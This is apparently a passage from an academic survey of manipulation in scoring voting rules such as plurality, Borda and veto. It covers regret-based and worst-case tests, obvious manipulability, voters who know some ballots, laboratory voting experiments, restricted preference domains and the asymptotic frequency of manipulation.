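$$f(P_i, Q_{-i}) \succeq_i f(P_i, P_{-i}) \quad\text{for all } Q_{-i}.$$

Then every false ballot $P_i'$ must satisfy

$$f(P_i, P_{-i}) \succeq_i f(P_i', P_{-i}).$$

The new test is weaker than strategy-proofness, which requires the second line to hold for every combination of the other voters' ballots. In the worst cases, however, the new test allows for a voter who knows every ballot.

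Ikeda argues that voters are most likely to lie in these cases. Polls and prediction markets often show who is about to win, and a voter who expects her worst result has little to lose. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people also weigh losses more heavily than gains and gamble to avoid them.

If a voter's last choice can win after she votes honestly, both the regret test and the worst-case test require that no other ballot of hers could have prevented that win. The tests differ when her last choice can't win. Her worst case is then a winner she ranks higher, and if she knows only who won, a lie that would have helped her might, as far as she can tell, have backfired. The worst-case test counts such a lie against the rule, but the regret test does not.

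### Why the veto rule needs 2m − 1 voters

Ikeda proved that with at least three alternatives and fixed-order tie-breaking, the veto rule is worst-case strategy-proof if and only if $n \ge 2m-1$. The regret test requires only $m-1$ voters.

Suppose a voter vetoes her last choice, z, which is also last in the tie-breaking order. Since z loses every tie, it can win only if each rival has more vetoes than z. Her own ballot has already given z one veto, so each of the $m-1$ rivals needs at least two, and these must come from the other $n-1$ voters. So z can win only if $n-1 \ge 2(m-1)$, or $n \ge 2m-1$.

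With that many voters, any voter's last choice can win despite her veto, because an alternative higher in the order is easier to elect. Her worst case is then a win for her last choice and, as in the regret test, she could not prevent it with any other ballot, so the rule passes.

With fewer voters, z cannot win if she vetoes it. Let a be first in the tie-breaking order, and suppose she ranks a second to last. Her worst case is now a win for a, which happens, for example, if everybody vetoes z. All the other alternatives then have no vetoes, and a wins the tie. If she had vetoed a instead, z would still have had at least one veto, and the next alternative in the order would have won. She prefers that alternative to a, so the rule fails.

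Below the threshold, the protection depends on where a voter's last choice falls in the tie-breaking order. If it is in place $j$, it can win only if the $j-1$ alternatives ahead of it get at least two vetoes each and the $m-j$ behind it get at least one each, which is possible when $n \ge m+j-1$. With five alternatives, this takes five voters if her last choice is first in the order and nine if it is last. The theorem uses the larger number because the rule has to pass for every possible ranking.

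With five alternatives and four to eight voters, the veto rule is therefore regret-free but not worst-case strategy-proof. In an example with eight voters and the order a, b, c, d, z, one voter ranks the alternatives b, c, d, a, z. The table shows two ways the other seven may have voted.

| Vetoes from the other seven | Winner if she vetoes z | Winner if she vetoes a |
|---|---|---|
| 7 for z | a | b |
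| 3 for b, 2 for c, 2 for d | a | z |

Her last choice cannot win if she votes honestly, so a is the worst winner she can get by doing so. The top row alone therefore makes the rule fail the worst-case test. But a voter who knows only that a won cannot tell the two rows apart, and in the bottom row the lie would have elected her last choice, so she has no reason to regret voting honestly.

With a ninth voter, the rule passes, but this manipulation is still possible. If all nine veto z, a still wins, and she could still have elected b by vetoing a. The lie no longer counts because her worst possible winner is now z, which would win if the other eight vetoed a, b, c and d twice each. A voter who knows that nobody wants z can gain just as easily with nine voters as with eight.

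### The other rules in the worst case

No other fixed-order scoring rule passes when $n \ge m$, so none passes with between $m$ and $2m-2$ voters. Ikeda proved that plurality, Borda and Dowdall fail with any number of voters and any way of breaking ties, except that plurality passes when there are two voters and one is a dictator.

No tie-break can prevent manipulation in the three-voter profile used earlier against rules with $s_1 > s_2$. All three alternatives tie, and whichever one wins is the last choice of some voter, who could have elected her second choice by ranking it first.

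In every profile that the proof uses for plurality with three or more voters, the manipulator's last choice wins, so these profiles also show regret. Plurality therefore fails the regret test under any method of breaking ties, not just under a fixed order or a designated voter's ranking.

The $k$-approval rules between plurality and veto also fail the worst-case test when there are three or more voters and a fixed order breaks ties. If the voters can cross out every alternative between them, the profile from the regret test works here too, with the winner in last place on the manipulator's ballot. If they cannot, suppose everybody crosses out the same alternatives and the first alternative in the order wins. A voter who ranks the winner just above the alternatives she crossed out gets her worst possible result, and she could have done better by crossing out the winner in place of one of them.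 Even 5-approval with seven alternatives and three voters, which is regret-free, fails the worst-case test this way.

### A voter who knows nothing

A voter at the other extreme knows only which winners each of her possible ballots could lead to. Troyan and Morrill proposed a test for people in this position in 2020, with matching and auctions in mind, and Aziz and Lam applied it to elections in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021). The voter compares ballots by their best and worst possible winners. A rule is not obviously manipulable if no dishonest ballot has a better best case or a better worst case than the honest one.

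The other voters' ballots can differ between the two cases, which makes the test easy to pass. A rule that is worst-case strategy-proof always passes the worst-case half of the test. If no lie beats honesty when honesty gives its worst result, then the worst result of any lie is no better than that.

For scoring rules, Aziz and Lam give a sufficient condition:

$$n > \frac{s_1}{s_1-s_2} + 1.$$

The condition comes from the case where the other $n-1$ voters all rank x first. Then x has at least $(n-1)s_1$ points. A rival gets at most $(n-1)s_2 + s_1$, when those voters all rank it second and the remaining voter ranks it first. The condition makes the first total larger, so the others can elect any alternative they agree on. Whatever ballot the remaining voter casts, the best possible winner is therefore her first choice and the worst is her last choice, and no lie can improve either.

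For plurality, the right-hand side is $1/(1-0) + 1 = 2$, so three voters are enough. For Borda, it is $(m-1)/1 + 1 = m$, so $m+1$ voters are enough, or six voters with five alternatives. These calculations set the lowest score to 0, which gives the tightest bound, because adding a positive constant to every score raises the right-hand side without changing the rule.

Three voters are enough for Borda and Dowdall. Aziz and Lam proved that a rule passes for every $n \ge 3$ if its scores strictly decrease down the ballot and the gaps between consecutive scores never grow. Borda's gaps are all equal and Dowdall's shrink, so both rules meet this condition.

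A large gap between the last two scores can cause failure. In an example from the same paper, three voters rank four alternatives, which get 6, 5, 4 and 0 points by position, and ties go to the alternative that comes first in the order a, b, c, d. One voter's honest ranking is a, b, d, c. If the others vote c, a, d, b and c, b, d, a, then c and d tie with 12 points each, and c, her last choice, wins. If she submits a, d, b, c, then c cannot win however the others vote. It gets at most 12 points, so it can win only if a and b score below 12 and d scores no more than 12. That would require a, b and d each to be last on at least one of the other two ballots, which have only two last places between them.

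For $k$-approval with fixed-order tie-breaking, the paper gives an exact condition. The rule is obviously manipulable if and only if

$$n \le \frac{m-2}{m-k}.$$

The $k$-approval rule passes the obvious-manipulation test when $(m-k)n \ge m-1$. Below this level, the lie that causes regret is also an obvious manipulation: a voter approves the last alternative in the tie-breaking order, which can never win, and withholds approval from the first. For the veto rule, the condition becomes $n \ge m-1$, the same as in the regret test. Rules between veto and plurality pass the regret test only when $(m-k)n = m-1$, but they pass the obvious-manipulation test for larger values too.

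Aziz and Lam also estimated the share of voters who could use an obvious manipulation by drawing a million random rankings for each case. With three voters and 21 alternatives, the share was 61% under the veto rule. It rose to 83% when each voter vetoed four alternatives, fell to 47% with six vetoes each, and was zero with seven, since $7 \times 3$ exceeds 20.

Under the veto rule, only the first four alternatives in the order can win. A voter can improve her worst case if her last choice is not one of these four, which has probability 17/21, and if the fourth alternative is not her least favorite of the four, which has probability 3/4. Multiplying these probabilities gives the figure for the veto rule, about 0.61.

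Ikeda objects that a test Borda passes is too weak for voting, since economists widely regard Borda as very easy to manipulate. The objection is fair if the test is supposed to predict which elections will suffer from strategic voting. But Borda's reputation rests largely on what informed voters can do, and the test concerns voters who know nothing, so Borda can pass it and still be easy to manipulate when voters know more.

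### A voter who knows some of the ballots

A voter may know how a few friends or colleagues will vote but nothing about the rest. *It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) measures a rule's resistance to manipulation by how many ballots such a voter must know before she has a dominating manipulation, which is a lie that, given the ballots she knows, sometimes helps her and never hurts her.

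The voter does not know the winner. Voters may abstain, and a tie counts as a separate outcome. If she prefers x to y, she ranks a tie between them below a win for x and above a win for y.

Having no safe and profitable lie when no ballots are known is different from not being obviously manipulable, and Hartman and colleagues treat the two properties as independent. Aziz and Lam's test is not the stronger one in general, although they describe it that way. A lie might improve a middling result in one case and change nothing in any other, so that it dominates honesty but leaves the best and worst results as they were.

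Hartman and colleagues proved that with $m \ge 3$ alternatives, no scoring rule offers a safe and profitable lie to a voter who knows at most

$$\frac{n+1}{m} - 2$$

other ballots. The proof takes any lie and builds a set of unknown ballots that makes it backfire.

Suppose the lie changes some scores, since otherwise it has no effect. Let y be the alternative that gains the most points from the lie. If several tie, let y be the one the voter likes best. Her favourite already gets the top score from her truthful ballot, so y is not her favourite. Let x be an alternative she prefers to y. By the choice of y, x gains less from the lie than y does.

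The unknown voters may now have voted as follows:

- For each known ballot, $m-1$ of them submit its rotations. If the known ballot is a, b, c, d, the rotations are b, c, d, a; c, d, a, b; and d, a, b, c. Each alternative takes each place once, so the group gives all of them the same total.
- Another $m-1$ voters submit the rotations of her own honest ballot, which balances that as well.
- A few more put x and y in the top two places, half with x first and half with y first, and between them rank every other alternative last at least once.
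- Anybody left over abstains.

If she votes honestly, x and y tie for first place, ahead of everything else. If she lies, y gains more than x and at least as much as any other alternative, so y wins alone. She prefers the tie to y winning alone, so the lie is not safe.

With 99 voters and five alternatives, the bound is $100/5 - 2 = 18$ known ballots. The construction uses all 99 voters' ballots: the 18 known ballots, their 72 rotations, the voter's own ballot and its four rotations, and four ballots from voters who favour x and y.

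For a voter who knows no other ballot, the bound covers every scoring rule when $n \ge 2m-1$. The threshold is the same as in the worst-case test, though the counting is different. It improves on Conitzer and colleagues' earlier result, which needed $6(m-2)$ other voters. With five alternatives, eight other voters are enough instead of 18, although the two results treat ties and abstention differently.

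How much more than this a voter must know depends on the rule. Hartman and colleagues give an upper bound of $\lceil n/2 \rceil + 1$ ballots for every scoring rule when $n \ge 2m$, meaning that knowing some set of that many ballots makes a safe and profitable lie possible. Plurality comes within one ballot of this limit when $n \ge 5$, and reaches it exactly when $n$ is even. Under the veto rule with $n \ge m^2$, a voter needs to know at most $\lfloor n/m \rfloor + 1$ ballots.

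The table gives the fewest ballots a voter must know for a safe and profitable lie to be possible with 99 voters and five alternatives. The upper figure for Borda comes from a more detailed formula in the same paper. Because Borda's scores are evenly spaced, that formula reduces to just over half the electorate.

| Rule | Known ballots needed |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 50 or 51 |
| Borda | Between 19 and 50 |
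| Veto | 20 |

The paper gives the veto figure only as 19 or 20, but a direct count shows that it is 20. Suppose a voter's last choice is z and she knows that 20 others will veto it. The remaining four alternatives share at most 79 vetoes, so one of them has 19 or fewer and z cannot win. She can safely veto her second-to-last choice instead.

Knowing 19 ballots is never enough for the voter to rule out electing her last choice, z, by changing her veto. Whatever those ballots contain, the other 79 voters could bring the totals, without her ballot, to 19 vetoes for z, 19 for any one other alternative x, and 20 for each of the rest. Then x wins alone if she vetoes z, but z wins alone if she vetoes x instead.

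Under plurality, by contrast, she must be sure that her favourite cannot win before she can safely vote for another alternative. Suppose she knows 51 ballots, of which 49 are for her third choice and two for her second. Her favourite cannot win, because her vote and all 47 unknown ones would give it only 48. If those 47 go to her second choice instead, it ties with the third at 49, and she can break the tie by voting for it.

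This reverses the order of plurality and veto in the regret test. A plurality voter who learns that her third choice won can infer that her vote for her favourite achieved nothing, but before the election she needs to see about half the ballots to be sure of this. Under the veto rule, a voter learns little from the winner's name about whether her veto mattered. Seeing a fifth of the ballots beforehand can be enough for her to know that it won't, because any group of more than $n/m$ voters can block the alternative they all rank last without her help.

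### What voters did in experiments

Laboratory elections offer some evidence on how much knowledge matters in practice. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, ran Borda elections at the University of Bonn with 144 participants. Committees of three chose among four alternatives, with a fixed order for ties, and the winner determined how much money each member received. The assigned preferences were:

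- informed voter: a, b, c, d
- second voter: b, a, c, d
- third voter: c, b, a, d

With scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, honest ballots give b 10 points, a 9 and c 8. The other voters know only their own preferences, but the informed voter can elect a by moving b to the bottom and d to second place, which leaves a with 9 points and b and c with 8 each.

In half of the sessions, the informed voter knew the others' preferences but had to vote at the same time as they did. In the other half, she voted last and saw their ballots. When informed voters knew only the preferences, they submitted a ballot that would have elected alternative a against honest opponents in 11% of cases under one set of payments and 17% under another. When they saw the ballots, they took 50% and 52% of their opportunities to get a better winner.

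Knowing the preferences did not make the lie safe, because it leaves *a* ahead by only one point. If the second voter swaps *a* and *c*, for example, *c* wins. The informed voter would gain five units of the experimental currency if *a* won instead of *b*, but would lose at least six if the lie led to *c* or *d* winning. In 47% of cases she instead moved *b* to the top of her ballot, which strengthened the alternative that was already going to win. Many participants said they wanted to avoid their third and fourth choices.

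Ikeda cites this experiment as evidence that voters lie to escape their worst result. The experiment supports the claim that fear of bad results shapes their ballots. But honest voting would have given these voters their second choice, and most of their lies protected that outcome. The worst-case test instead concerns lies by a voter whose worst possible outcome is about to happen.

In Kube and Puppe's main experiment, voters who knew nothing about the others were honest 75% of the time, compared with 31% for informed voters. In a follow-up with 96 new participants, none of whom had information about the others, 26 of the 32 in the first role ranked the alternatives honestly, as did about 73% of the rest. Most uninformed voters therefore behaved as the no-information test would suggest under Borda. About a quarter lied anyway, and some questionnaire answers suggest that they wanted to do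 something more interesting than report their preferences.

None of these voters knew only the winner. *The Problem of the Divided Majority* (Granic, 2016) comes closer. Its 336 participants voted in groups of seven, and each group held eight elections in a row with unchanged preferences. Half of the participants knew only their own preferences and the past results. Of the seven voters, two ranked the alternatives a, d, c, b, two ranked them c, d, a, b, and three ranked them b, d, c, a. Under plurality, honest votes elect b, which four of the seven rank last.

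Those four learned quickly. Without information about preferences, they voted for their first choice 88.5% of the time in the first two elections of a series but only 59.9% in the last two. The median group elected b in 88% of the first two elections and in none of the last two. This matches the regret test's prediction that, under plurality, a voter who has seen her last choice win stops voting for her favourite.

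However, the voters could not tell from past results which compromise to choose. The natural candidate was d, which a majority prefers to each of the others, but it won only 9% of plurality elections when voters had no information and 54% when everyone knew the preferences. The regret test leaves out this coordination problem because it considers one voter who changes her ballot while the rest keep theirs.

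Granic found that voters under Borda also used lies that can backfire. When voters had no information about preferences, 46.5% of ballots were honest. In another 18.7%, voters moved their favourite down to second place, usually to support d. In 23.9%, they kept their favourite on top but raised their last choice above a rival. The earlier Borda example showed that burying a rival can be risky for someone who knows only the winner, though these voters knew somewhat more because they had seen several results.

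Other experiments also find that behaviour depends on the rule and on what voters know. *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) compared plurality, approval voting and Borda, and found the most sincere votes under plurality and the fewest under Borda. *Information and Strategic Voting* (Tyszler and Schram) studied plurality with three options and found that how much people voted strategically depended partly on the information they had.

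The evidence favours different assumptions for different elections. The no-information test suits a single vote among strangers, and the regret test suits a group that repeatedly hears only who won. When colleagues know how the others intend to vote, counting known ballots is more realistic. But none of these experiments used the veto rule, so they do not show whether people would find its manipulations or how they would respond to the risk of electing their last choice.

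### The thresholds for five alternatives

The table assumes at least three voters. The first three rows use fixed-order tie-breaking, and the last two treat ties as outcomes. "Enough" marks a condition that guarantees a pass but may be stricter than necessary.

| Test | What the voter knows | Veto | 2- and 3-approval | Plurality | Borda and Dowdall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not obviously manipulable | Nothing | $n \ge 4$ | $n \ge 3$ | $n \ge 3$ | $n \ge 3$ |
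| Regret-free | The winner | $n \ge 4$ | Never | Never | Never |
| Worst-case strategy-proof | Every ballot, in her worst cases | $n \ge 9$ | Never | Never | Never |
| No safe and profitable lie | No other ballot | $n \ge 9$ is enough | $n \ge 9$ is enough | $n \ge 5$ is enough | $n \ge 9$ is enough |
| No safe and profitable lie | 18 other ballots | $n \ge 99$ is enough | $n \ge 99$ is enough | $n \ge 36$ is enough | $n \ge 99$ is enough |

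## Restricted preferences under which a scoring rule is strategy-proof

The tests so far allow voters to hold any ranking but weaken strategy-proofness. We can instead keep strategy-proofness in full and rule out some rankings in advance. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then does not apply, because it assumes that voters may hold any strict ranking.

A preference domain is the set of rankings that voters may hold and may submit as ballots. A rule is strategy-proof on a domain if no voter can ever gain by submitting a ranking other than their true one, whatever the others submit.

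The three-voter profile at which every rule with $s_1 > s_2$ can be manipulated shows why ballots must be restricted too. Its rankings are a, c, b; c, b, a; and b, a, c. The second voter gains by submitting b, c, a, a ranking that none of the three voters holds. If every voter must submit one of the three rankings in the profile, she cannot submit b, c, a, and under Borda no other false ballot helps her.

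### Borda and rankings in a circle

Swapping the names b and c turns these rankings into a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Each is a cyclic permutation of the others, meaning that moving the bottom alternative to the top once or twice turns one into another.

Consider a voter whose true ranking is a, b, c. The table shows how many Borda points each of her three possible ballots adds to one alternative's lead over another.

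| Ballot | a over b | a over c | b over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (honest) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| b, c, a | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 1 | −1 | −2 |

If b wins, she prefers only a to b, so the first column matters. If c wins, she prefers both a and b to c, so the other two columns matter. Her honest ballot gives the largest number in every column, so a lie cannot raise a preferred alternative's score relative to the winner's. The argument doesn't depend on the number of voters or the fixed tie-breaking order, and it works the same way for the other two rankings.

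It also extends to any number of alternatives. The alternatives are placed around a circle, and each voter ranks them clockwise from her favourite. Every voter who prefers x to y then ranks x higher by the same number of places, which is the number of clockwise steps from x to y. Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi (2006) call this the equal rank difference condition in *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count* and prove that it makes Borda strategy-proof under every fixed tie-breaking order.

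Borda's equal steps are essential here. With three alternatives and scores $(1, t, 0)$, the ballot a, b, c puts a ahead of b by $1-t$, while c, a, b puts a ahead of b by $t$. Suppose b is winning. If $t$ is below ½, as under plurality, a voter with the ranking c, a, b can help a against b by reporting a, b, c. If $t$ is above ½, as under the veto rule, a voter with the ranking a, b, c can help a against b by reporting c, a, b. At ½ the two ballots give a the same lead over b, so neither lie helps.

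### Why the tie-breaking order matters

Barbie and colleagues call a domain rich if every alternative is at the top of at least one ranking in it. A requirement like this excludes trivial cases such as a domain with a single ranking, where no voter can lie. They proved that if Borda is strategy-proof on a rich domain under every fixed tie-breaking order, the domain consists of all cyclic permutations of one ranking.

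Borda also fails to be strategy-proof on other rich domains, such as preferences over parties ordered from left to right. Suppose a is a party of the left, b one of the centre and c one of the right, and the domain includes the rankings a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, b, a. These rankings are single-peaked, meaning that voters agree on the left–right order of the parties and like a party less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. Electing the median voter's favourite is strategy-proof for such preferences when the number of voters is odd.

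- If $n$ is even, let half the voters rank the parties a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. All three parties have $n$ points. If c wins the tie, any supporter of a can elect b by submitting b, a, c.
- If $n$ is odd, give c one more supporter than a. Then c has $n+1$ points, b has $n$ and a has $n-1$. The same lie brings b level with c, and b wins if it comes first in the tie-breaking order.

Every rich domain with three alternatives either is cyclic or, after we rename the alternatives, contains three rankings of this form. So with three alternatives the characterisation holds separately for each $n \ge 2$. The general theorem assumes that Borda is strategy-proof for every number of voters, and its proof uses many copies of a profile to ensure that only a few alternatives can win. The positive half of the result does not need this assumption.

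Borda can be strategy-proof on a domain that is not cyclic if ties are broken by a particular order. Barbie and colleagues give an example with four rankings: a, b, c, d; b, a, d, c; c, d, a, b; and d, c, b, a. If ties go to the first alternative in the order a, b, c, d, Borda is strategy-proof on this domain for any number of voters.

A two-voter example shows the effect of the tie-breaking order. Suppose one voter ranks the alternatives b, a, d, c and the other ranks them c, d, a, b. All four have 3 points, and a wins the tie. If the second voter submits d, c, b, a instead, b and d rise to 4 points each while a and c fall to 2. This lie elects b, her last choice, if the tie-breaking order is a, b, c, d, but it elects d, which she prefers to a, if the order is a, d, b, c. The rule is therefore strategy-proof on this domain under the first order but not under the second.

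Without the richness condition, Borda is strategy-proof on more domains. Any domain with only two rankings has equal rank differences, so Borda is strategy-proof for an electorate divided into two uniform camps. If one camp ranks the alternatives a, b, c, d, the other ranks them d, b, c, a, and each has one voter, the compromise b wins with 4 points to 3 each for a and d. This result also depends partly on limiting ballots to the rankings in the domain. If the first voter could submit a, c, b, d, all four alternatives would tie on 3 points, and a might win.

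### Where circular preferences could arise

With five alternatives, a cyclic domain contains only five of the 120 possible rankings, and each ranking belongs to only one cyclic domain. Barbie and colleagues conclude that Borda resists manipulation poorly, since the rich domains on which it is strategy-proof are few and small. Cyclic domains also cause the most trouble for majority voting. If three voters hold the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, one each, then majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

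Such preferences could arise when the alternatives form a cycle. Suppose a factory will run one bus a day, at 06:00, 14:00 or 22:00, and all workers want to wait as little as possible after their shifts. A worker who finishes at 13:00 ranks the times 14:00, 22:00, 06:00, and one who finishes at 21:00 ranks them 22:00, 06:00, 14:00. The first choice determines the rest of the ranking, so workers need only report their first choice, and the factory can work out the Borda points.

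A worker who finishes at 13:00 but hates travelling at night would rank the times 14:00, 06:00, 22:00, which is outside the domain. She may have a reason to misreport her first choice. The guarantee still holds for the others, because it covers any combination of ballots from the domain, whether or not those ballots are honest. But if many workers have such preferences, the guarantee applies to few of them.

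### Plurality needs two contenders

Restricting the admissible rankings does less to prevent manipulation under plurality. Only first places count, so a voter who wants to vote for $y$ instead of her favourite needs just one admissible ranking with $y$ at the top. Sanver (2008), in *Strategy-proofness of the plurality rule over restricted domains*, proved that for every $n \ge 2$, plurality is strategy-proof under every fixed tie-breaking order if and only if at most two alternatives ever appear first in the admissible rankings.

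If only two alternatives can be ranked first, plurality is a majority vote between them, and a voter can't gain by voting for the less preferred one. With five or more voters, plurality is no longer strategy-proof once a third alternative can be ranked first, whatever fixed order is used to break ties. For example, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting when there are five voters, ties are broken in the order x, y, z, and any of the three can be ranked first.

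- If some supporter of z prefers x to y, let two voters like her support z, two support y and one support x. Then y ties with z and wins. If one supporter of z votes for x instead, x ties with y and wins.
- If every supporter of z prefers y to x, let two voters support x, two support y and one support z. Then x wins the tie, and the supporter of z can elect y by voting for it.

Smaller electorates allow a few more domains, provided somebody chooses the order to suit the domain.

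| Voters | When plurality is strategy-proof under at least one fixed order |
|---|---|
| 2 | For every voter, among the possible first choices that precede her favourite in the order, later ones are better |
| 3 | At most two alternatives are ever first, or exactly three are and nobody ranks a particular one of them below the other two |
| 4 | As for three voters, but in the case of three first choices, everybody who ranks that particular alternative first must also agree on which of the other two is better |
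| 5 or more | At most two alternatives are ever first |

The condition for three voters fits a contest between left, centre and right in which nobody likes the centre least. If ties go to the centre, the centre wins whenever the three voters support different parties. The left's supporter could elect the right by voting for it, but she prefers the centre to the right.

With two voters, plurality is strategy-proof if preferences are single-peaked and ties go to the alternative further to the left. It then elects the further left of the two voters' favourites, and the other voter can only move the result further left, away from her own favourite.

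On every rich domain with three or more alternatives, plurality is manipulable under at least one tie-breaking order, whereas Borda is strategy-proof under all of them on rich domains that are cyclic. Sanver notes that Borda looks less manipulable by this comparison, which can reverse when the domain isn't rich. Suppose every voter ranks a or b first and can rank c second or third. Plurality is then strategy-proof, but Borda can be manipulated. If one of two voters ranks a, b, c and the other ranks b, a, c, then a and b tie. When the tie is broken in favor of b, the first voter can elect a by submitting a, c, b.

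The condition concerns what voters sincerely like best, so a real election with two serious parties may not satisfy it. If supporters of small parties vote for a large one because their own cannot win, they are already voting strategically.

### Voters who only sort alternatives into good and bad

Another restriction is to dichotomous preferences, where each voter divides the alternatives into a good group and a bad group and is indifferent within each. Vorsatz (2005), in *Dichotomous Preferences, Truth-Telling and Collective Action*, studies scoring rules for such voters. He leaves ties unbroken and assumes that a voter ranks a good alternative winning alone above a tie between a good and a bad one, and that tie above a bad one winning alone.

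To apply a scoring rule, he gives alternatives in the same group the average score of the places they occupy together. Under Borda with five alternatives, two good ones share the scores 4 and 3 and get 3½ points each, while the three bad ones share 2, 1 and 0 and get 1 point each. The gap is 2½. If four alternatives are good, they get 2½ points each and the bad one gets 0, so the gap is 2½ again. In general, when a voter considers $g$ of $m$ alternatives good, the gap is

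$$\frac{2m-g-1}{2} - \frac{m-g-1}{2} = \frac{m}{2}.$$

Since $g$ cancels, a good alternative always gains the same advantage over a bad one. Borda therefore elects the alternative that the most voters consider good. This is approval voting, in which each voter can approve any number of alternatives and the one with the most approvals wins. If more voters consider one alternative good than any other, it also beats each rival by majority vote, so Borda and majority rule no longer conflict here.

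Approval voting is strategy-proof for any number of these voters. If a bad alternative wins, an honest voter has already given every good alternative the largest lead over it that her ballot allows.

Under other scoring rules, a voter can gain by misreporting how many alternatives she likes. With three alternatives and scores $(1, t, 0)$, the gap between a good alternative's score and a bad one's is $1 - \tfrac{t}{2}$ when one alternative is good and $\tfrac{1+t}{2}$ when two are. Under plurality ($t = 0$), a voter who likes two alternatives can double the gap between one of them and the bad alternative by claiming to like only that one. Under the veto rule ($t = 1$), a voter who likes one alternative can double its gap over one of the bad ones by claiming to like the other bad one too. The two gaps are equal only when $t = \tfrac12$.

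The same is true of longer ballots. Let $S$ be the sum of all the scores, and suppose that the gap is $c$ for every $g$. Then the top $g$ scores must add up to

$$\frac{gS}{m} + \frac{c\,g(m-g)}{m}.$$

Subtracting the corresponding sum for $g-1$ gives the score for place $g$. This score falls by the same amount, $2c/m$, at each step down the ballot, so the rule is Borda. Vorsatz proved by a longer route that with at least three voters, Borda is the only strategy-proof scoring rule for dichotomous preferences. With two voters and three alternatives, rules with $t$ below ½ are not strategy-proof, but those with $t$ of ½ or more, including the veto rule, can be.

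### How far the good-and-bad domain can grow

Vorsatz also asks whether Borda stays strategy-proof if some voters make finer distinctions. He uses a stronger definition of a rich domain that requires each alternative to be the only good one in some dichotomous preference. Under this definition, the domain of all dichotomous preferences is maximal, meaning that adding any other preference makes Borda manipulable.

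Every alternative placed between the top group and the bottom group widens the gap between them by half a point. Suppose there are three alternatives and a voter likes only x, which ties with z when she votes honestly. Her honest ballot gives x 1½ points more than z. If the ballot also allows the strict ranking x, y, z, she can widen the gap to 2 points and make x win alone.

The abstract of the 2006 working paper *Scoring rules on dichotomous preferences* states that this is the only maximal rich domain when there are at least three voters. The thesis proves it for any number of voters except three, and gives a counterexample for three. In the counterexample's domain, voters either like exactly one of x, y and z, or hold the strict ranking x, y, z. If one voter likes only y, another likes only z and the third submits x, y, z, then y wins. If the third voter instead claims to like only x,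 all three alternatives tie. Borda is strategy-proof on the counterexample's domain as long as a voter with the ranking x, y, z is indifferent between y winning and the three-way tie.

Dichotomous preferences are easier to find than circular ones. Vorsatz mentions kidney patients, for whom a donor is either compatible or not, and recruiters who have seen only brief applications. For the committee of five with forty applicants, no $k$-approval rule is regret-free under a fixed tie-breaking order. But if the members only distinguish acceptable applicants from unacceptable ones, the committee can instead let each member cross out as many names as she likes. No member can then gain by lying, even if she knows every other ballot.

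The guarantee depends on the members' opinions, which a simpler ballot does not simplify. A member who thinks one applicant excellent, another adequate and the rest poor has to decide whether to approve the adequate one. Approving helps if that applicant's main rival is a poor one, but it can hurt if the rival is the excellent one. Approval voting may therefore be strategy-proof when the committee draws up a shortlist from written applications, but not after the interviews, when members may see finer differences between applicants.

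## How often, and by how much, a fully informed voter can gain

Suppose again that voters may hold any ranking, and that one voter knows all the other ballots before she casts her own. With at least three voters and three alternatives, she can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking, whichever scoring rule is used. The rules differ in how often she can gain and by how much, and neither measure ranks them as the regret test does. The veto rule, which is regret-free when $n \ge m-1$, does poorly on both measures.

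### One vote against a growing margin

Studies of how often a voter can gain usually assume an impartial culture, in which each voter is equally likely to hold any of the $m!$ rankings, independently of the others. They measure frequency as the probability that at least one voter can gain by lying when all the others vote honestly.

Under Borda with three alternatives, each ballot puts either a or b ahead of the other by one or two points. These leads mostly cancel out, so the gap between the two totals grows much more slowly than the number of voters. With $n$ voters, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2n}$, which is about 14 points for 100 voters and about 1,414 for a million. A voter who prefers b to a already puts b at least one point ahead, and no ballot can put b more than two ahead, so her lie can shift the gap by only one point. As $n$ grows, the gap spreads over more values, and the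 chance that it is small enough for one point to matter shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

The same reasoning works for any scoring rule. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the lead that one ballot gives a over b. A voter can shift the gap by at most $s_1 - s_m$, so in a large electorate the chance that b trails a by an amount she could make up is at most about

$$\frac{s_1-s_m}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi n}}.$$

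Peleg (1979), in *A note on manipulability of large voting schemes*, proved that for a broad class of rules based on ballot positions, the chance of manipulation approaches zero as the electorate grows. Baharad and Neeman (2002), in *The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules*, derived the bound above and showed that it shrinks at the same rate for a coalition of any fixed size. Slinko (2002), in *On asymptotic strategy-proofness of the plurality and the run-off rules*, proved a lower bound for plurality that is also proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the rate cannot be improved for that rule.

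The table gives the chance that some voter can gain when there are three alternatives and a fixed order breaks ties. The figures for three voters come from counting all 216 profiles. The others use the large-electorate approximation, which is $0.85/\sqrt n$ for Borda and $1.47/\sqrt n$ for plurality and veto.

| Voters | Plurality | Borda | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | 23.6% | 26.4% |
| 100 | 15% | 8.5% | 15% |
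| 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.85% | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15% | 0.085% | 0.15% |

Baharad and Neeman report a lower figure for Borda, 7.9% with 51 voters, but their formula gives nearly 12%. Both numbers are for a single pair of alternatives, whether or not they are in the lead.

Borda resists manipulation less well than plurality with three voters but better in large electorates. This fits Nitzan's finding in *The vulnerability of point-voting schemes to preference variation and strategic manipulation* (1985) that Borda is more open to manipulation than plurality when there are few enough voters, but that neither rule is always safer. Nitzan also found that adding alternatives makes manipulation more frequent under both rules, whereas adding voters reliably makes it less frequent only once the electorate is large.

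Small electorates are less regular partly because a close result is not enough. Somebody must also hold a ranking that lets her exploit it. Pritchard and Wilson (2009), in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, give an example with eight voters under Borda:

- two voters: a, c, b
- two voters: a, b, c
- three voters: b, c, a
- one voter: c, a, b

The totals are 9 for a, 8 for b and 7 for c. Only one point separates a from b, but the three voters who prefer b to a already rank b first and a last, so they cannot do more to help b against a. No single voter can gain. Two of the three could together bring c level with a by moving c to the top. In a large impartial culture, every ranking almost certainly has some supporters, so some voters who prefer b to a can still raise b or lower a.

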